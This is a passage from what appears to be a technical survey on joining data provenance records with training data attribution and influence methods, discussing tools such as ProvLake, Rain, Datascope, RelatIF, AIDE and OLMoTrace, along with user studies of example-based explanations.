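*Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning* (Souza, Azevedo and colleagues, 2022), the paper on ProvLake, gives the clearest figure for running time, an overhead of less than 1% on a cluster with 946 graphics processors. That would add less than six minutes to a ten-hour job.

The percentage overhead is low partly because run-level software records only an event when a step starts or finishes, and perhaps a few measurements in between, so recording time doesn't grow with every row of data. The percentage also depends on how long the job takes. Two seconds of recording is negligible in an overnight training run but would double the time of a two-second preparation script. The result from a large cluster is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of recording cells in a small table.

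Padovani and colleagues describe yProv4ML's overhead as minimal. They report file sizes but not how much it slows training. In their example, a record with all its metrics in PROV-JSON took up 39.82 MB. Moving the metrics into separate files designed for numerical data reduced the total to 2.74 MB with Zarr and 2.35 MB with NetCDF, a saving of more than 93%. Much of the saving comes from no longer storing numbers as text, which is inefficient. Ordinary compression alone reduced the original file to 8.65 MB, while the smallest compressed alternative was 2.14 MB, about a quarter of that size.

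| Tool | What it covers | Format | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV-ML | Data curation, data preparation and learning | Terms from W3C PROV and ML Schema | None of its own, as it is a vocabulary |
| ProvLake | Data and steps across several workflows | Can use PROV-ML | Less than 1% overhead, according to Souza and colleagues |
| MLflow2PROV | MLflow experiments and Git history | W3C PROV graph | Not given by Padovani and colleagues |
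| yProv4ML | Artifacts, parameters and metrics for each run | PROV-JSON, with optional Zarr or NetCDF files | 39.82 MB in one example, or 2.35 to 2.74 MB with separate metric files; no running time |

Computing time and storage are probably not the main obstacles at this level. Padovani and colleagues also blame the work of adding a tracking tool to existing code, and benefits that developers may not see until much later. Tools such as MLflow2PROV avoid some of that work by reading records people already keep. In Schlegel and Sattler's survey, about 64% of the systems could collect at least some artifacts without extra instructions in the code.

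### Do provenance tools stop where training begins?

Row-level tools such as Chapman and colleagues' software track data up to the prepared table but do not record the training step. This limitation does not apply to provenance tools in general.

In Schlegel and Sattler's survey, 86% of the systems widely or fully supported designing, training, evaluating and improving models. About 75% met the lower standard of supporting at least one of data cleaning, labelling and feature preparation. More systems handled models than handled any kind of data, and most offered little help with collecting data. Many tools therefore start at about the point where row-level tools stop. PROV-ML, MLflow2PROV and yProv4ML all cover training explicitly.

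These percentages don't prove that the records continue unbroken from data to model, because a system can support model training and trace the history of datasets without connecting the two. In the published totals, about 55 of the 64 systems support the model stage and about 33 offer lineage, so at least 24 must do both (55 + 33 − 64). About 11 systems offer provenance in the stricter sense, and at least two of those must also support the model stage. The real numbers could be much higher, but finding them would require checking the individual systems.

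The claim is more accurate if it is about the level of detail. Run-level records continue through training because they treat the whole dataset as one item. Row-level records track each loan separately, but they usually end when the training algorithm combines the loans into one set of parameters. A few research systems carry finer lineage through that step.

Even recording the lineage of every row would not measure each row's influence on a model. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) similarly argues, with an experiment on financial risk, that knowing the source of a synthetic example does not establish whether keeping or removing it would improve a later model.

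With a good run-level record, the lender could trace the 35.4% estimate for application 48 to the model, then to the training run and the table of past loans. If the lender later discovered that an entire file of loans listed the wrong outcomes, it could use the same record to find every model trained on that file.

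## What is gained by joining influence with data lineage?

If the lender traces application 48 back to a table of 100,000 past loans, it has far more row histories than anyone could read. It can use influence scores to choose which ones to read first. That is the main reason to join the scores with lineage, but the evidence that this helps comes mostly from small demonstrations.

### Three passengers and a doubtful age

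Missier and colleagues worked through an example with the Titanic passenger list, a common teaching dataset. Their script drops names, tickets and cabin numbers, fills in missing ages with the median, and one-hot encodes class, sex and port of departure. A small neural network then predicts who survived. They picked a test passenger at random, number 436, and used TracIn to find the training passengers who most influenced the prediction.

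| Passenger | Role | Class | Sex | Age | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 436, Lucile Carter | Prediction to explain | First | Female | 14 | Yes |
| 234, Lillian Asplund | Most influential | Third | Female | Missing or 5 | Yes |
| 775, Elizabeth Hocking | Second | Second | Female | 54 | Yes |
| 262, Edvin Asplund | Third | Third | Male | 3 | Yes |

The researchers consider the accuracy of this ranking outside the scope of their example. They suggest the passengers might be similar in age or sex, but survival is the only thing in the table that all four share. Lillian and Edvin Asplund were brother and sister and travelled on the same ticket, so the network received nearly the same row for both, apart from age and sex. Removing one of them might therefore change little while the other remained. A network this small takes little time to retrain, so the researchers could have checked the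 ranking by removing each passenger in turn and retraining with several random seeds.

The recorded history of passenger 234 also has a problem. The published graph shows her age as missing and the script filling it in with the median, which gives 5. But a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, already lists her age as 5, so there was nothing to fill in. If her age had been missing, the median would have made her an adult. Among the first 333 passengers, fewer than one in ten of the recorded ages are 5 or below. This is a guess, but the researchers may have blanked out her age for the illustration and the real one ended up in the graph.

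The example shows that software can take a row number from TracIn and look up the row's history in PROLIT, but it doesn't show this leading to a discovery. Going by the Hugging Face copy, none of the three influential passengers needed an age filled in, and their histories contain only routine steps. Many influential rows will probably have equally uneventful histories. Such a history can still be useful, because the user can see from it that the script didn't invent the values.

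### When the fault affects every row

PROXAI, which Lazzaro and colleagues presented in 2026, uses influence functions and TracIn to find influential training rows, and SHAP to find the columns that matter most across many predictions. The user can then open the part of the provenance graph that matches those rows or columns, or ask about it in ordinary language.

Their main example is a neural network that predicts income from census data. It was right for 99.8% of the training examples but only 30.75% of the test examples. SHAP ranked the family relationship column far above all the others. The developer used that column's history to retrieve the code that turned its categories into numbers. The code had encoded the target (the income group the model was supposed to predict) and stored the result in the relationship column, so the model's input contained the answer during training. After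 the developer corrected that one line and reran the pipeline, test accuracy rose to 82.54%.

The rerun is good evidence that this line caused most of the problem. The case provides much less evidence about influential examples, because feature attribution found the fault. Influence scores could hardly have helped, since the mistake was in every row and tracing any row's history would have led to the same line of code.

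A developer could also have found this fault by checking whether any column matched the target exactly, or by reading through the pipeline's feature transformations. There were only 14, so a developer reading them in random order would have had to read 7.5 on average to find the faulty one. Lazzaro and colleagues call the scenario "deliberately simple" and don't compare the tool with these alternatives.

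A provenance record can hide an error. In the example, the graph described the faulty step as "Label encoding of the relationship column". Label encoding usually means replacing categories with numbers, so the description sounded harmless. It matched what the programmer meant to do, and only the code showed what the step did.

Column histories are also useful when nothing is wrong. Oliveira, Duarte and Cordeiro (2024), in *Machine Learning Model Explainability supported by Data Explainability*, stored each column's contribution to a model alongside the steps that created the column. In their Titanic experiment, a user who sees the column name Groupsize in a ranking can look up its history and learn that it counts women or children with the same last name, which the name alone doesn't explain. A user can therefore trace a SHAP result to a column's history, though not to individual training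 rows.

### Starting from a wrong total

Sometimes a user can see that a total is wrong without knowing which predictions caused the error. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) presents Rain, a system for database queries that use a model's predictions. The user complains about a result, for example that a count should be higher, and Rain looks for training examples whose removal would correct the result.

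Suppose the lender's model gives three borrowers default probabilities of 70%, 30% and 20%. With a cut-off of 50%, the query counts one predicted default, but the lender is sure there should be two. Rain can proceed in two ways.

TwoStep first finds the smallest set of prediction changes that would satisfy the complaint, then uses influence functions to find the training examples behind those predictions. Here it could change the prediction for either the second borrower or the third. Either change would fix the count, but if TwoStep picks the wrong one, it will search for the causes of a correct prediction.

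Holistic avoids the choice. It replaces each yes-or-no prediction in the query's provenance polynomial with its probability, using these rules:

- x AND y becomes xy
- x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)
- NOT x becomes 1 − x

The count becomes 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.2, and the complaint becomes a quantity to reduce, q = (1.2 − 2)² = 0.64. Since q changes smoothly with the model's parameters, it can replace the test loss in the influence function formula. Rain removes the ten highest-ranked training examples, retrains and repeats. The rules treat x and y as independent, which is not always true, but they keep the calculation manageable.

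To test this, Wu and colleagues planted systematic errors. In a task that matched publication records, they relabelled half of the true matches as non-matches. In a spam task, they labelled every training email containing a certain word as spam. Each score below is the share of planted errors found, averaged over every point down the list and scaled so that a perfect list scores about 1.

| Planted errors | Self-influence | Training loss | TwoStep | Holistic |
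|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication matches | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Emails containing "deal" | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Emails containing "http" | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Self-influence did well in Koh and Liang's spam experiment, where the wrong labels were random. Systematic errors are harder to find because the model learns them as a real pattern, so the individual examples don't stand out. A complaint adds information from outside the training data. In a test with handwritten digits, a single complaint about the number of 1s was enough to find nearly all the planted errors, while TwoStep needed more than 200 individually corrected predictions to score 0.87. The user didn't need to know the exact count, only whether it should be higher or lower.

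Rain uses lineage on the output side of the model, while PROLIT uses it on the input side. Rain follows a query result back to the predictions and then to the training examples, but no further. To find out why those examples were wrong, someone would still need a record of how they were prepared.

Complaints about unfairness also usually concern many predictions. Gopher, the system in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021), looks for groups of training examples that contribute to a model's bias and describes each group with up to four conditions. On credit data, one group with 5% of the examples explained more than half of the model's bias, and removing another with about 6% reduced the bias by almost 36%. The examples in these groups were mostly older people labelled as low credit risks. Gopher doesn't trace the examples any further, but a lender with this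 description can search its provenance records for where the labels for older borrowers came from.

The size of the group matters. In data that included marital status, removing everyone who was married eliminated nearly all the bias, but married people made up about 47% of the data. Gopher gave this group a low score for interestingness and left it out of its top explanations. That seems sensible, because a developer can learn very little about what went wrong from a group that large.

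### Scoring the raw records directly

*Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) presents Datascope, which calculates Shapley values for the raw records instead of the prepared rows. For any subset of raw records, the provenance polynomials determine which training rows the pipeline would produce. Datascope can therefore calculate a raw record's effect without rerunning the pipeline for each subset.

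This can give a different answer from scoring the training rows and then tracing them back. Suppose a script makes two slightly altered copies, A and B, of photograph 1, and a single version, C, of photograph 2. The model gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture. A is the most similar, then C, then B. A and B have the right label, and C has the wrong one. If a correct prediction is worth 1 and a wrong one or none is worth 0, the Shapley values are 5/6 for A, 1/3 for B and −1/6 for C.

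| Raw photograph | Sum of its training pictures' scores | Score calculated for the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 + 1/3 = 7/6 | 1 |
| 2 | −1/6 | 0 |

C looks harmful because it spoils the prediction in one of the six possible orders, when B is present and A is not. The real script cannot produce that situation, since A and B come from the same photograph. Photograph 2 makes no difference to the prediction in any possible case, but applying influence and lineage one after the other would still have marked it as harmful.

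Datascope can calculate these values quickly for three kinds of pipeline: those that turn each record into one training row, those that make several rows from a record, and those that also join each record to another table. It replaces the real model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which lets it count the relevant subsets without listing them. Karlaš and colleagues report that Datascope is up to 10,000 times faster than methods that sample random subsets and retrain, and that it finds bad data about as well or better. The sampling methods could take an hour for 1,000 examples.

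Their other approximation affects the lender's filled-in incomes. Datascope calculates any statistic that a step takes from the whole table, such as an average, once and keeps it fixed, whichever records are missing. If the lender fills in incomes with a median, a loan's score would therefore leave out its small effect on the 5,000 filled-in incomes. Karlaš and colleagues argue that such statistics barely change when one record is missing from a large dataset, and they recommend sampling where the approximations fail. With this simplification, Datascope could handle a large majority of the roughly 500,000 Microsoft pipelines they examined.

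### Recording the model's own calculations

A provenance graph can also cover the computation inside the model. *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI* (Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich, 2024) records every value and operation that goes into a prediction. Many feature attribution methods change one input at a time and rerun the whole model. With the graph, the software can recalculate only the values between the changed input and the output.

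The benefit depends on how densely the model is connected. For a text classifier built as a network of probabilities, where most inputs affect only a small part of the calculation, explanations were up to 100,000 times faster. In an ordinary neural network for credit scores, almost every intermediate value depends on every input, so the full lineage graph saved almost no time. Leaving out the least important connections made explanations up to four times faster, but recording the lineage made predictions take at least 40% longer.

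These explanations are about inputs, not training examples, but Zhang and colleagues also recorded the training of k-means, which sorts data points into clusters around central points. To delete a training point, their software removes it from the record and updates only the clusters and points that the deletion affects. This gives the same result as retraining without that point, but was more than 5 times faster with 10 clusters and 35 times faster with 100. The software uses provenance to speed up leave-one-out retraining and does not estimate influence. This would be much harder for a neural network, where one training step affects nearly every later calculation.

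Turnau, Akwari and colleagues (2023) take a related approach in *Provenance-based Explanations for Machine Learning (ML) Models*. They write a model as a set of queries in Datalog, a logic-based database language, then rewrite the queries to record provenance and calculate explanations during training. Based on a preliminary evaluation, they describe the computation required as reasonable.

### How do the errors combine?

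An explanation that joins the two methods must identify the right rows, trace their complete lineage and find the preparation step that accounts for the influence. If each part were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the whole explanation would be right about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

Rain gives some evidence that this happens in practice. TwoStep and Holistic use the same influence function, but TwoStep first has to guess which predictions are wrong, and it scored 0.71 on the publication data while Holistic scored 0.99. Wu and colleagues conclude that errors in one step carry over to the next, and that separate steps can't share information. When they replaced 80% of the complaints about query results with corrected predictions, TwoStep did about as well as Holistic. Chaining methods can therefore work, but only if the first step is reliable.

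A wrong influence score is particularly hard to notice, because almost any row has a history that could look suspicious. In the lender's table, 5% of the loans have a filled-in income, so 20 loans picked at random have a 64% chance of including at least one. A user who finds one filled-in income among the 20 most influential loans has therefore learned very little. Finding eight would tell them more, since the chance of that in a random selection is about three in a million. Even then, the filling rule might not be the cause. For example, the loans with missing incomes might all come from the same branch.

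Counting across many rows also makes the method less sensitive to errors in the ranking. Suppose 40% of the truly influential loans have a filled-in income, so a perfect list of 20 would contain eight such loans on average. If random loans replaced half the list, it would still contain 4.5 on average, compared with one in an entirely random list. Someone who reads only the top loan's history, as in the Titanic example, would have a random loan half the time.

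Counting doesn't help if the ranking is consistently wrong. A median income puts a loan in the middle of the range, where leverage is usually low, so 5,000 loans filled in by a bad rule could shift the whole model without any of them ranking near the top. Missier and colleagues suggest studying whether different influence methods agree, which would catch some errors, but two methods could easily share this one.

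### How could someone test the joined method?

None of these studies shows that influence and lineage together find a faulty preparation step faster than lineage alone. Wu and colleagues planted wrong labels and counted how many their system found. Karlaš and colleagues simulated repairing the data in the order of each method's ranking. Both are good ways to test whether a system finds bad records, and they could be adapted to test whether it finds bad steps.

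The researchers would plant one fault at a time, such as a wrong unit, a bad join or an incorrect filling rule, in a realistic pipeline. They would compare the joined method with at least three alternatives: reading the steps in order, following the columns that SHAP ranks highest, and reading the histories of random training rows. The last comparison is the most important because both methods use the same lineage and differ only in how the rows are chosen. The researchers would measure the number of steps or rows inspected before finding the fault, and the computing time.

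The result should depend heavily on how many rows the fault affects. If it affects all of them, as in the PROXAI example, one random row is enough and influence adds nothing. If it affects 5%, someone reading random rows would need to read 20 on average to find an affected one. If they instead read from a list of influential rows, 40% of which are affected, they would need to read about 2.5. The joined method therefore helps most with faults that affect few rows but strongly affect the prediction in question.

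After finding a suspicious step, the tester would correct it, rerun the pipeline and check whether the prediction changes more than it does when only the random seed changes. Some pipelines should contain no planted fault. Otherwise, a method that always leads people to some plausible-looking step would seem more successful than it is.

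## Do people understand and use these explanations?

What people need from a list of influential training examples depends on their aim. An analyst at the lender might want to predict how the model will treat the next application, or find out why it got the last one wrong. A credit officer has to decide whether to rely on the 35.4% estimate for application 48. A musician whose recordings were used to train a model may want credit for them. The same list could help with one of these aims and be useless for another.

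Many user studies also show people training examples chosen only for their similarity to the input, so good results in those studies don't mean that influence scores would help people too.

### Deciding whether to trust an output

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier had labelled pictures correctly (*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*). Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap of the important pixels, and others saw the three training pictures most similar to the input according to the network's internal features. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

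| Extra information | ImageNet (1,000 varied classes) | Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The training pictures helped on ImageNet but did harm on the dogs. The pictures always came from the class the classifier had predicted. If it mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, people saw three lorikeets and might notice the difference. Most people can't tell similar dog breeds apart, so three pictures of the wrong breed may have looked convincing.

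The classifier was wrong about two thirds of the pictures in the test pool, some of which the researchers had altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67% on the dogs, better than any group did. People accepted too many wrong labels, and the training pictures made this worse. In a smaller test on ImageNet, 11 AI experts found similar training pictures more useful than GradCAM.

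*Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019) describes an experiment in which people could check the training points with higher or lower influence on a prediction. Seeing these points raised trust significantly, but only if they had high influence and the model performed well. Somewhat reassuringly, the examples didn't make people trust a weak model more. But the researchers set out to "boost user trust", whereas a credit officer needs to trust the good estimates more and the bad ones less. A model that performs well overall still makes mistakes, and a general rise in trust could make them harder to catch.

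In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) gave 83 people predictions from a model that deserved no trust. It predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which lawyers in the United States must pass, and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass.

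One group saw only basic information about the model, the candidate and the prediction. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's features and profiles of the three most similar candidates in the training data. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two. Its members also rated their trust in the model at 25.3 on average, compared with 16.8 in the first group. Nobody worked out the model's rule completely.

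The similar candidates were real and their details were correct. But the profiles showed their actual exam results, not the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The model used only race and gender, so a candidate with similar grades was irrelevant to its decision. Correll and colleagues added the charts and profiles together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

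### Finding a fault

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues began by asking who would want this kind of explanation. In 2023 they interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care, human resources and autonomous vehicles. Six built models and four used them. None was familiar with training data attribution.

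The developers cared a lot about training data, because problems such as missing entries and wrong labels often caused models to fail. One thought that attribution could save time by pointing to faulty data. Some interviewees wanted to see faulty examples and others wanted examples similar to the case in question, so a single list might not satisfy both. The people who only used models generally had little interest in the data or no time to look at it. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the interviews, describes end users as open to such explanations but not treating them as a priority.

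In a 2024 survey, 31 model developers each worked through two imaginary debugging tasks, one with a bird classifier and one with a credit scoring model. For each task, they saw an error and a mock-up of a debugging tool filled with results from real models. They could choose which change to a training example the tool scored (removing it, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight), how the tool measured the effect of that change, and how many examples it showed, from one to ten.

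Researchers most often study how removing one example affects the loss, but no developer chose that combination. Developers chose removal 38% of the time, extra weight 39% of the time, and changing the label the rest of the time. Their choice depended largely on what they suspected. Someone who thought the training set had too few birds of one kind wanted to know what adding more would do, which a removal score doesn't measure directly.

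The developers' clearest preference was for more examples. In 64% of cases they asked for ten, the most the tool allowed, and nobody asked for just one. They said a group gave a better overview of the error and let them check their suspicions. This favours methods that attribute an output to a group of examples, although those methods usually choose the group by its combined effect, whereas the developers wanted groups that made sense to a person.

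Nguyen and colleagues surveyed developers about their preferences but didn't check whether anyone found the true cause of an error, or found it faster with the tool than without it. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one with the largest performance gain. The samples were also small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts.

Researchers have tested provenance records with people even less. *Provenance-based explanations: are they useful?* (2022) reports a first study on record linkage, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing. It found that explanations based on provenance "may not have the desired effect". These explanations describe how the data was processed, so the result doesn't apply to explanations that show influential or similar training examples. But it is a warning for anyone who wants to combine influence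 with lineage, because doing so produces provenance graphs that someone has to read.

### Predicting the model and giving credit

None of these experiments had people predict what a model would do next, the most direct test of whether they understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) similarly criticizes research on incorrect explanations for mostly measuring how accurate a person and a model are together. That accuracy can change because the person relies on the model more or less, without understanding it any better. Measuring trust doesn't test understanding either, since an explanation can raise people's trust in a model when they still don't know how it works.

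The lender could run a fairly simple test of whether these explanations help its analysts understand the model. For several predictions, it could show one group of analysts the most influential past loans, a second group the most similar loans, and a third group random loans, then ask everyone to guess the model's estimates for new applications. If the first group did no better than the third, the analysts would have learned nothing about the model's behaviour from the influential loans, however accurate the influence scores were.

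Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) studied credit for generated music in *Exploring Musical Roots*. They worried that people who use a music generator may copy an artist's work without knowing it. Their method converts recordings into lists of numbers and uses them to find the training music closest to a generated piece. They checked it with a listening study, but listeners can only judge whether two pieces sound alike, not whether one influenced the model. Resemblance may be all that matters to a musician worried about copying, but it is a poor basis for dividing payments by contribution.

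### Which examples should people see?

A model may have millions of training examples, and a person will read perhaps five or ten. Choosing the ones with the highest influence scores often selects outliers or mislabeled examples. These affect many predictions, so the same few keep appearing as the explanation for quite different inputs.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) propose a correction in *RelatIF*. Write I(z, z′) for the influence of training example z on test case z′, measured as how fast the loss on z′ falls when z gains weight. Now suppose one may change the weight of a single example, but only until the parameters have moved a fixed distance δ. Which example changes the loss on z′ the most? An extra weight of ε moves the parameters by about ε‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*)‖, where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. The largest weight allowed is therefore δ divided by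 that length. The loss on z′ changes by ε times the influence, so the best example is the one with the largest value, ignoring the sign, of

I(z, z′) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*)‖

A second version limits the expected change in the model's losses in general, and divides by the square root of the example's self-influence:

I(z, z′) / √I(z, z)

Suppose an unusual loan has an influence of 6 on a prediction and a self-influence of 100, while an ordinary loan has an influence of 3 and a self-influence of 4. The unusual loan ranks first by the plain score. The corrected score divides influence by the square root of self-influence, which gives 6/10 = 0.6 for the unusual loan and 3/2 = 1.5 for the ordinary loan, so the ordinary loan ranks first.

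Barshan and colleagues used plain influence functions and RelatIF to list the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Plain influence functions filled the 50,000 places with only 4,869 different images, so each appeared about ten times on average. RelatIF used 26,430 different images, each appearing about twice on average. The network gave the correct label an average probability of 0.511 for the images chosen by plain influence functions and 0.928 for those chosen by RelatIF, so RelatIF's choices were much more typical.

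The example that RelatIF ranks first can't have more estimated influence on the prediction than the first one on the plain list, and it will often have less. If the lender deleted that example and retrained the model, the estimate for application 48 might hardly change. Barshan and colleagues accept that a developer may need to see outliers, but argue that outliers make an unsatisfying explanation for an end user because they don't inspire confidence in the model. That is a strange reason to hide them, because if the estimate really depended on a loan with the wrong outcome, the credit officer should have less confidence in it.

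### Showing both sides

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) object to RelatIF on similar grounds in *AIDE*. An outlier can be the best explanation for another outlier. Their method keeps outliers if they are relevant to the case, and sorts the influential examples into four groups:

| Group | Effect on the prediction | Label | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Helps | Same as predicted | Similar cases with this label |
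| Support by contrast | Helps | Different | What the other class looks like |
| Oppose | Hurts | Different | Similar cases with the other label |
| Oppose by contrast | Hurts | Same as predicted | Cases with this label that don't look like this one |

Which groups AIDE shows depends on why the person is asking. For a correct prediction it shows the two supporting groups, for an ambiguous one it shows Support and Oppose, and for a wrong one it shows all four. Within each group, the software first discards examples with little influence, and then looks for a small set E that makes this as large as possible:

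Σ over z in E of [α|I(z, z′)| + βP(z, z′)] + γD(E)

P measures how similar the example is to the test case, and D measures how different the chosen examples are from one another. The researchers set α = 0.2, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. AIDE therefore picks examples that are both influential and similar to the test case, with a good deal of weight on similarity.

AIDE was compared with other methods on a set of text messages with a planted rule. The set included 110 added messages in French, of which 88 were labeled spam and 22 were not. A good explanation for a new French message should include both kinds. With AIDE, 99% of the supporting examples and 90% of the opposing ones were French messages of the expected kind. Plain influence functions did about as well, with 93% and 91%. RelatIF scored only 59% and 25%, because the 22 exceptions had high losses and it treated them as outliers. AIDE had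 a clearer advantage over plain influence functions on a rule about short messages with question marks, with 88% against 52% for the supporting examples.

Nematov and colleagues then showed AIDE's explanations to 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors. Among those with less knowledge of machine learning, 87% agreed that the examples helped them understand a correct prediction, and 67% said the same about a wrong one. Everyone agreed that the contrasts helped. These are the volunteers' own opinions, since the study didn't test their understanding. The researchers didn't compare AIDE with other methods because volunteers might guess which one they were supposed to prefer. That risk is real, but randomly assigning each volunteer to a single method would have reduced it. Without a comparison, we can't tell from these figures whether AIDE works better than a plain list.

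### Scoring a set without asking people

Ten influential examples can also be nearly identical, in which case the last nine add little. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), who also compared attribution methods with one another, propose a way to judge a whole set in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*. They try to rebuild the gradient G of the output from a weighted average of the gradients of the chosen examples. If Ĝ is the best attempt, the score is

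‖G‖² / ‖G − Ĝ‖²

with both parts averaged over the outputs being explained. If the remaining error is half as long as G, the score is 4. A score below 1 means that the chosen examples are worse than nothing. A second copy of an example can't improve the score, since its gradient points the same way as the first. The calculation needs no retraining.

They tested sets of 1 to 25 examples on three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Common ways of choosing examples, such as taking those with the highest influence scores, often did worse than picking at random. This may be partly due to how the sets were scored. The weights must add up to 1, so if a set is a single outlier with a very long gradient, that gradient can't be scaled down. Schoenegger and Roth got better results by starting from the 100 highest-ranked examples and choosing a few that represented the rest.

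Schoenegger and Roth checked the score by training each model for one more step on the chosen set. They found that the score could predict whether this step made the original output more likely. This is evidence that the examples are relevant to the model, but it does not show whether a person learns more from a high-scoring set. They leave that question to future user studies.

### Is a list of causes an explanation?

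Even if five past defaults really did raise the estimate for application 48, one can argue that they don't explain it. Matlin and colleagues point out that influence scores don't show why an example mattered, so the officer has to guess from what the loans have in common. In their survey, *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) note that if two objects are both red and round, a person may think the colour matters when the model is using the shape. They add that influential examples are harder to interpret than similar ones.

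Guessing is riskier because loans can share features by coincidence. If each loan has 20 unrelated yes-or-no features, each true of half the loans, five loans picked at random will all agree on at least one feature about 72% of the time, so an officer who looks for a pattern will usually find one. With ten loans the chance falls to about 4%, so developers have good reason to ask for ten. Asking for ten doesn't help if the software chose the loans for their similarity, because they will then share many features by design.

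Contrasting examples can rule out some guesses. If the five defaults and the repaid loans that pulled the estimate down were all for consolidating debts, the purpose of the loan probably isn't what separates them. One can also test a guess directly on the model. Poché and colleagues describe a method for image classifiers that changes the colour or shape in a picture and measures how much this reduces the picture's similarity to an example, according to the model. The lender could change the purpose of the loan on application 48 and run the model again. This would show whether the model uses the loan's purpose, but not whether it learned to use it from those five loans.

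The reply to this argument is that people can test a list of causes. If the lender deletes the five loans and retrains the model, the estimate should fall by about the predicted amount. The lender can also use the list to repair the model, for example by correcting the records if two of the five loans have the wrong outcome on file. Poché and colleagues make a similar point about contrastive examples, which show how a different input would have changed the output. Unlike influential examples, they argue, contrastive examples don't show what led to the model's present state or how to change it.

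This reply works well for developers, who can correct the data and retrain the model. It does little for the applicant, who can do neither and would still have to guess what the five borrowers had in common. In the interviews, too, developers saw a use for attribution, while people who only used models mostly had other priorities.

Even a developer who has repaired the model may not know why the repair worked. In one of Nematov and colleagues' examples, a classifier mistook a fish for a dog, and the supporting and opposing training pictures all had people in them. The researchers guessed that the classifier associated people with dogs, and found other misclassified fish pictures that also contained people. This is some evidence for the guess, but they would also need to know how often people appear in the fish pictures that the classifier got right. A better test would be to retrain the classifier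 twice, once with added pictures of people holding fish and once with the same number of added fish pictures without people. If only the pictures with people removed the errors, the developer would have a repaired model and good evidence for the guess.

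## Who can trace a prediction when the training data are secret?

The lender built the model and has the data, so it can test an explanation by deleting past loans and retraining, but the applicant it refused can't. People who use commercial language models are in much the same position. The companies behind these models don't disclose their training data, as Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*.

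### What each method needs

| Method | Needs from the model | Needs from the data | Who can usually use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining, datamodels | Training code and settings | The whole training set | The developer |
| Influence functions | Weights and gradients | The training examples | The developer, or anyone if the weights and data are public |
| TracIn | Checkpoints, learning rates and gradients | The training examples | A developer that kept the checkpoints |
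| MAGIC | A full record of the training run, including random settings | The whole training set, in order | A developer that kept the record |
| Text matching | Only the output | The whole training set, with an index | The developer, or anyone if the data are public |
| Source tags | A model trained to output them | Nothing further | Anyone who has the debug token |
| Row lineage | Nothing | Raw data and preparation logs, or code to rerun | Whoever prepared the data |

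Tracing a prediction with influence functions requires knowing what the model trained on, as well as having its weights. Anyone can download Llama 3.2-1B and calculate a gradient for any document they have. But unless they know whether the model trained on that document, they can't tell whether the influence score describes an effect the document had or one it would have if someone added it to the training data.

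Some cloud companies give customers partial access by letting them fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. Suppose the lender uses such a service to train a model on 2,000 of its old letters, and the model then writes an oddly worded refusal. The lender can't calculate gradients, but it can pay for another fine-tuning run without some of the letters and compare the results. The service could also calculate influence scores for the lender, but a ranking of the letters would put one of them first even if the wording came from the model's original training and not from any letter. Rosser and Lee's work on chatbot habits suggests that this is a real risk.

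An auditor has whatever access the developer, a contract or a court allows. The person affected by a prediction usually has only the output and perhaps their own record. If they can query the model repeatedly, they can use LIME to find out which parts of the input mattered, but not to identify training examples.

### Matching an answer against an open corpus

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights and training data of its OLMo models, so outsiders can use any tracing method they have the computing power to run. The institute also offers a much faster tool, OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It highlights parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents containing them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

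OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array, so it doesn't have to read through all this text for every answer. A suffix is the text from any position to the end, and the index puts all the suffixes in alphabetical order. If the whole corpus were "the cat sat on the mat", the order would be:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

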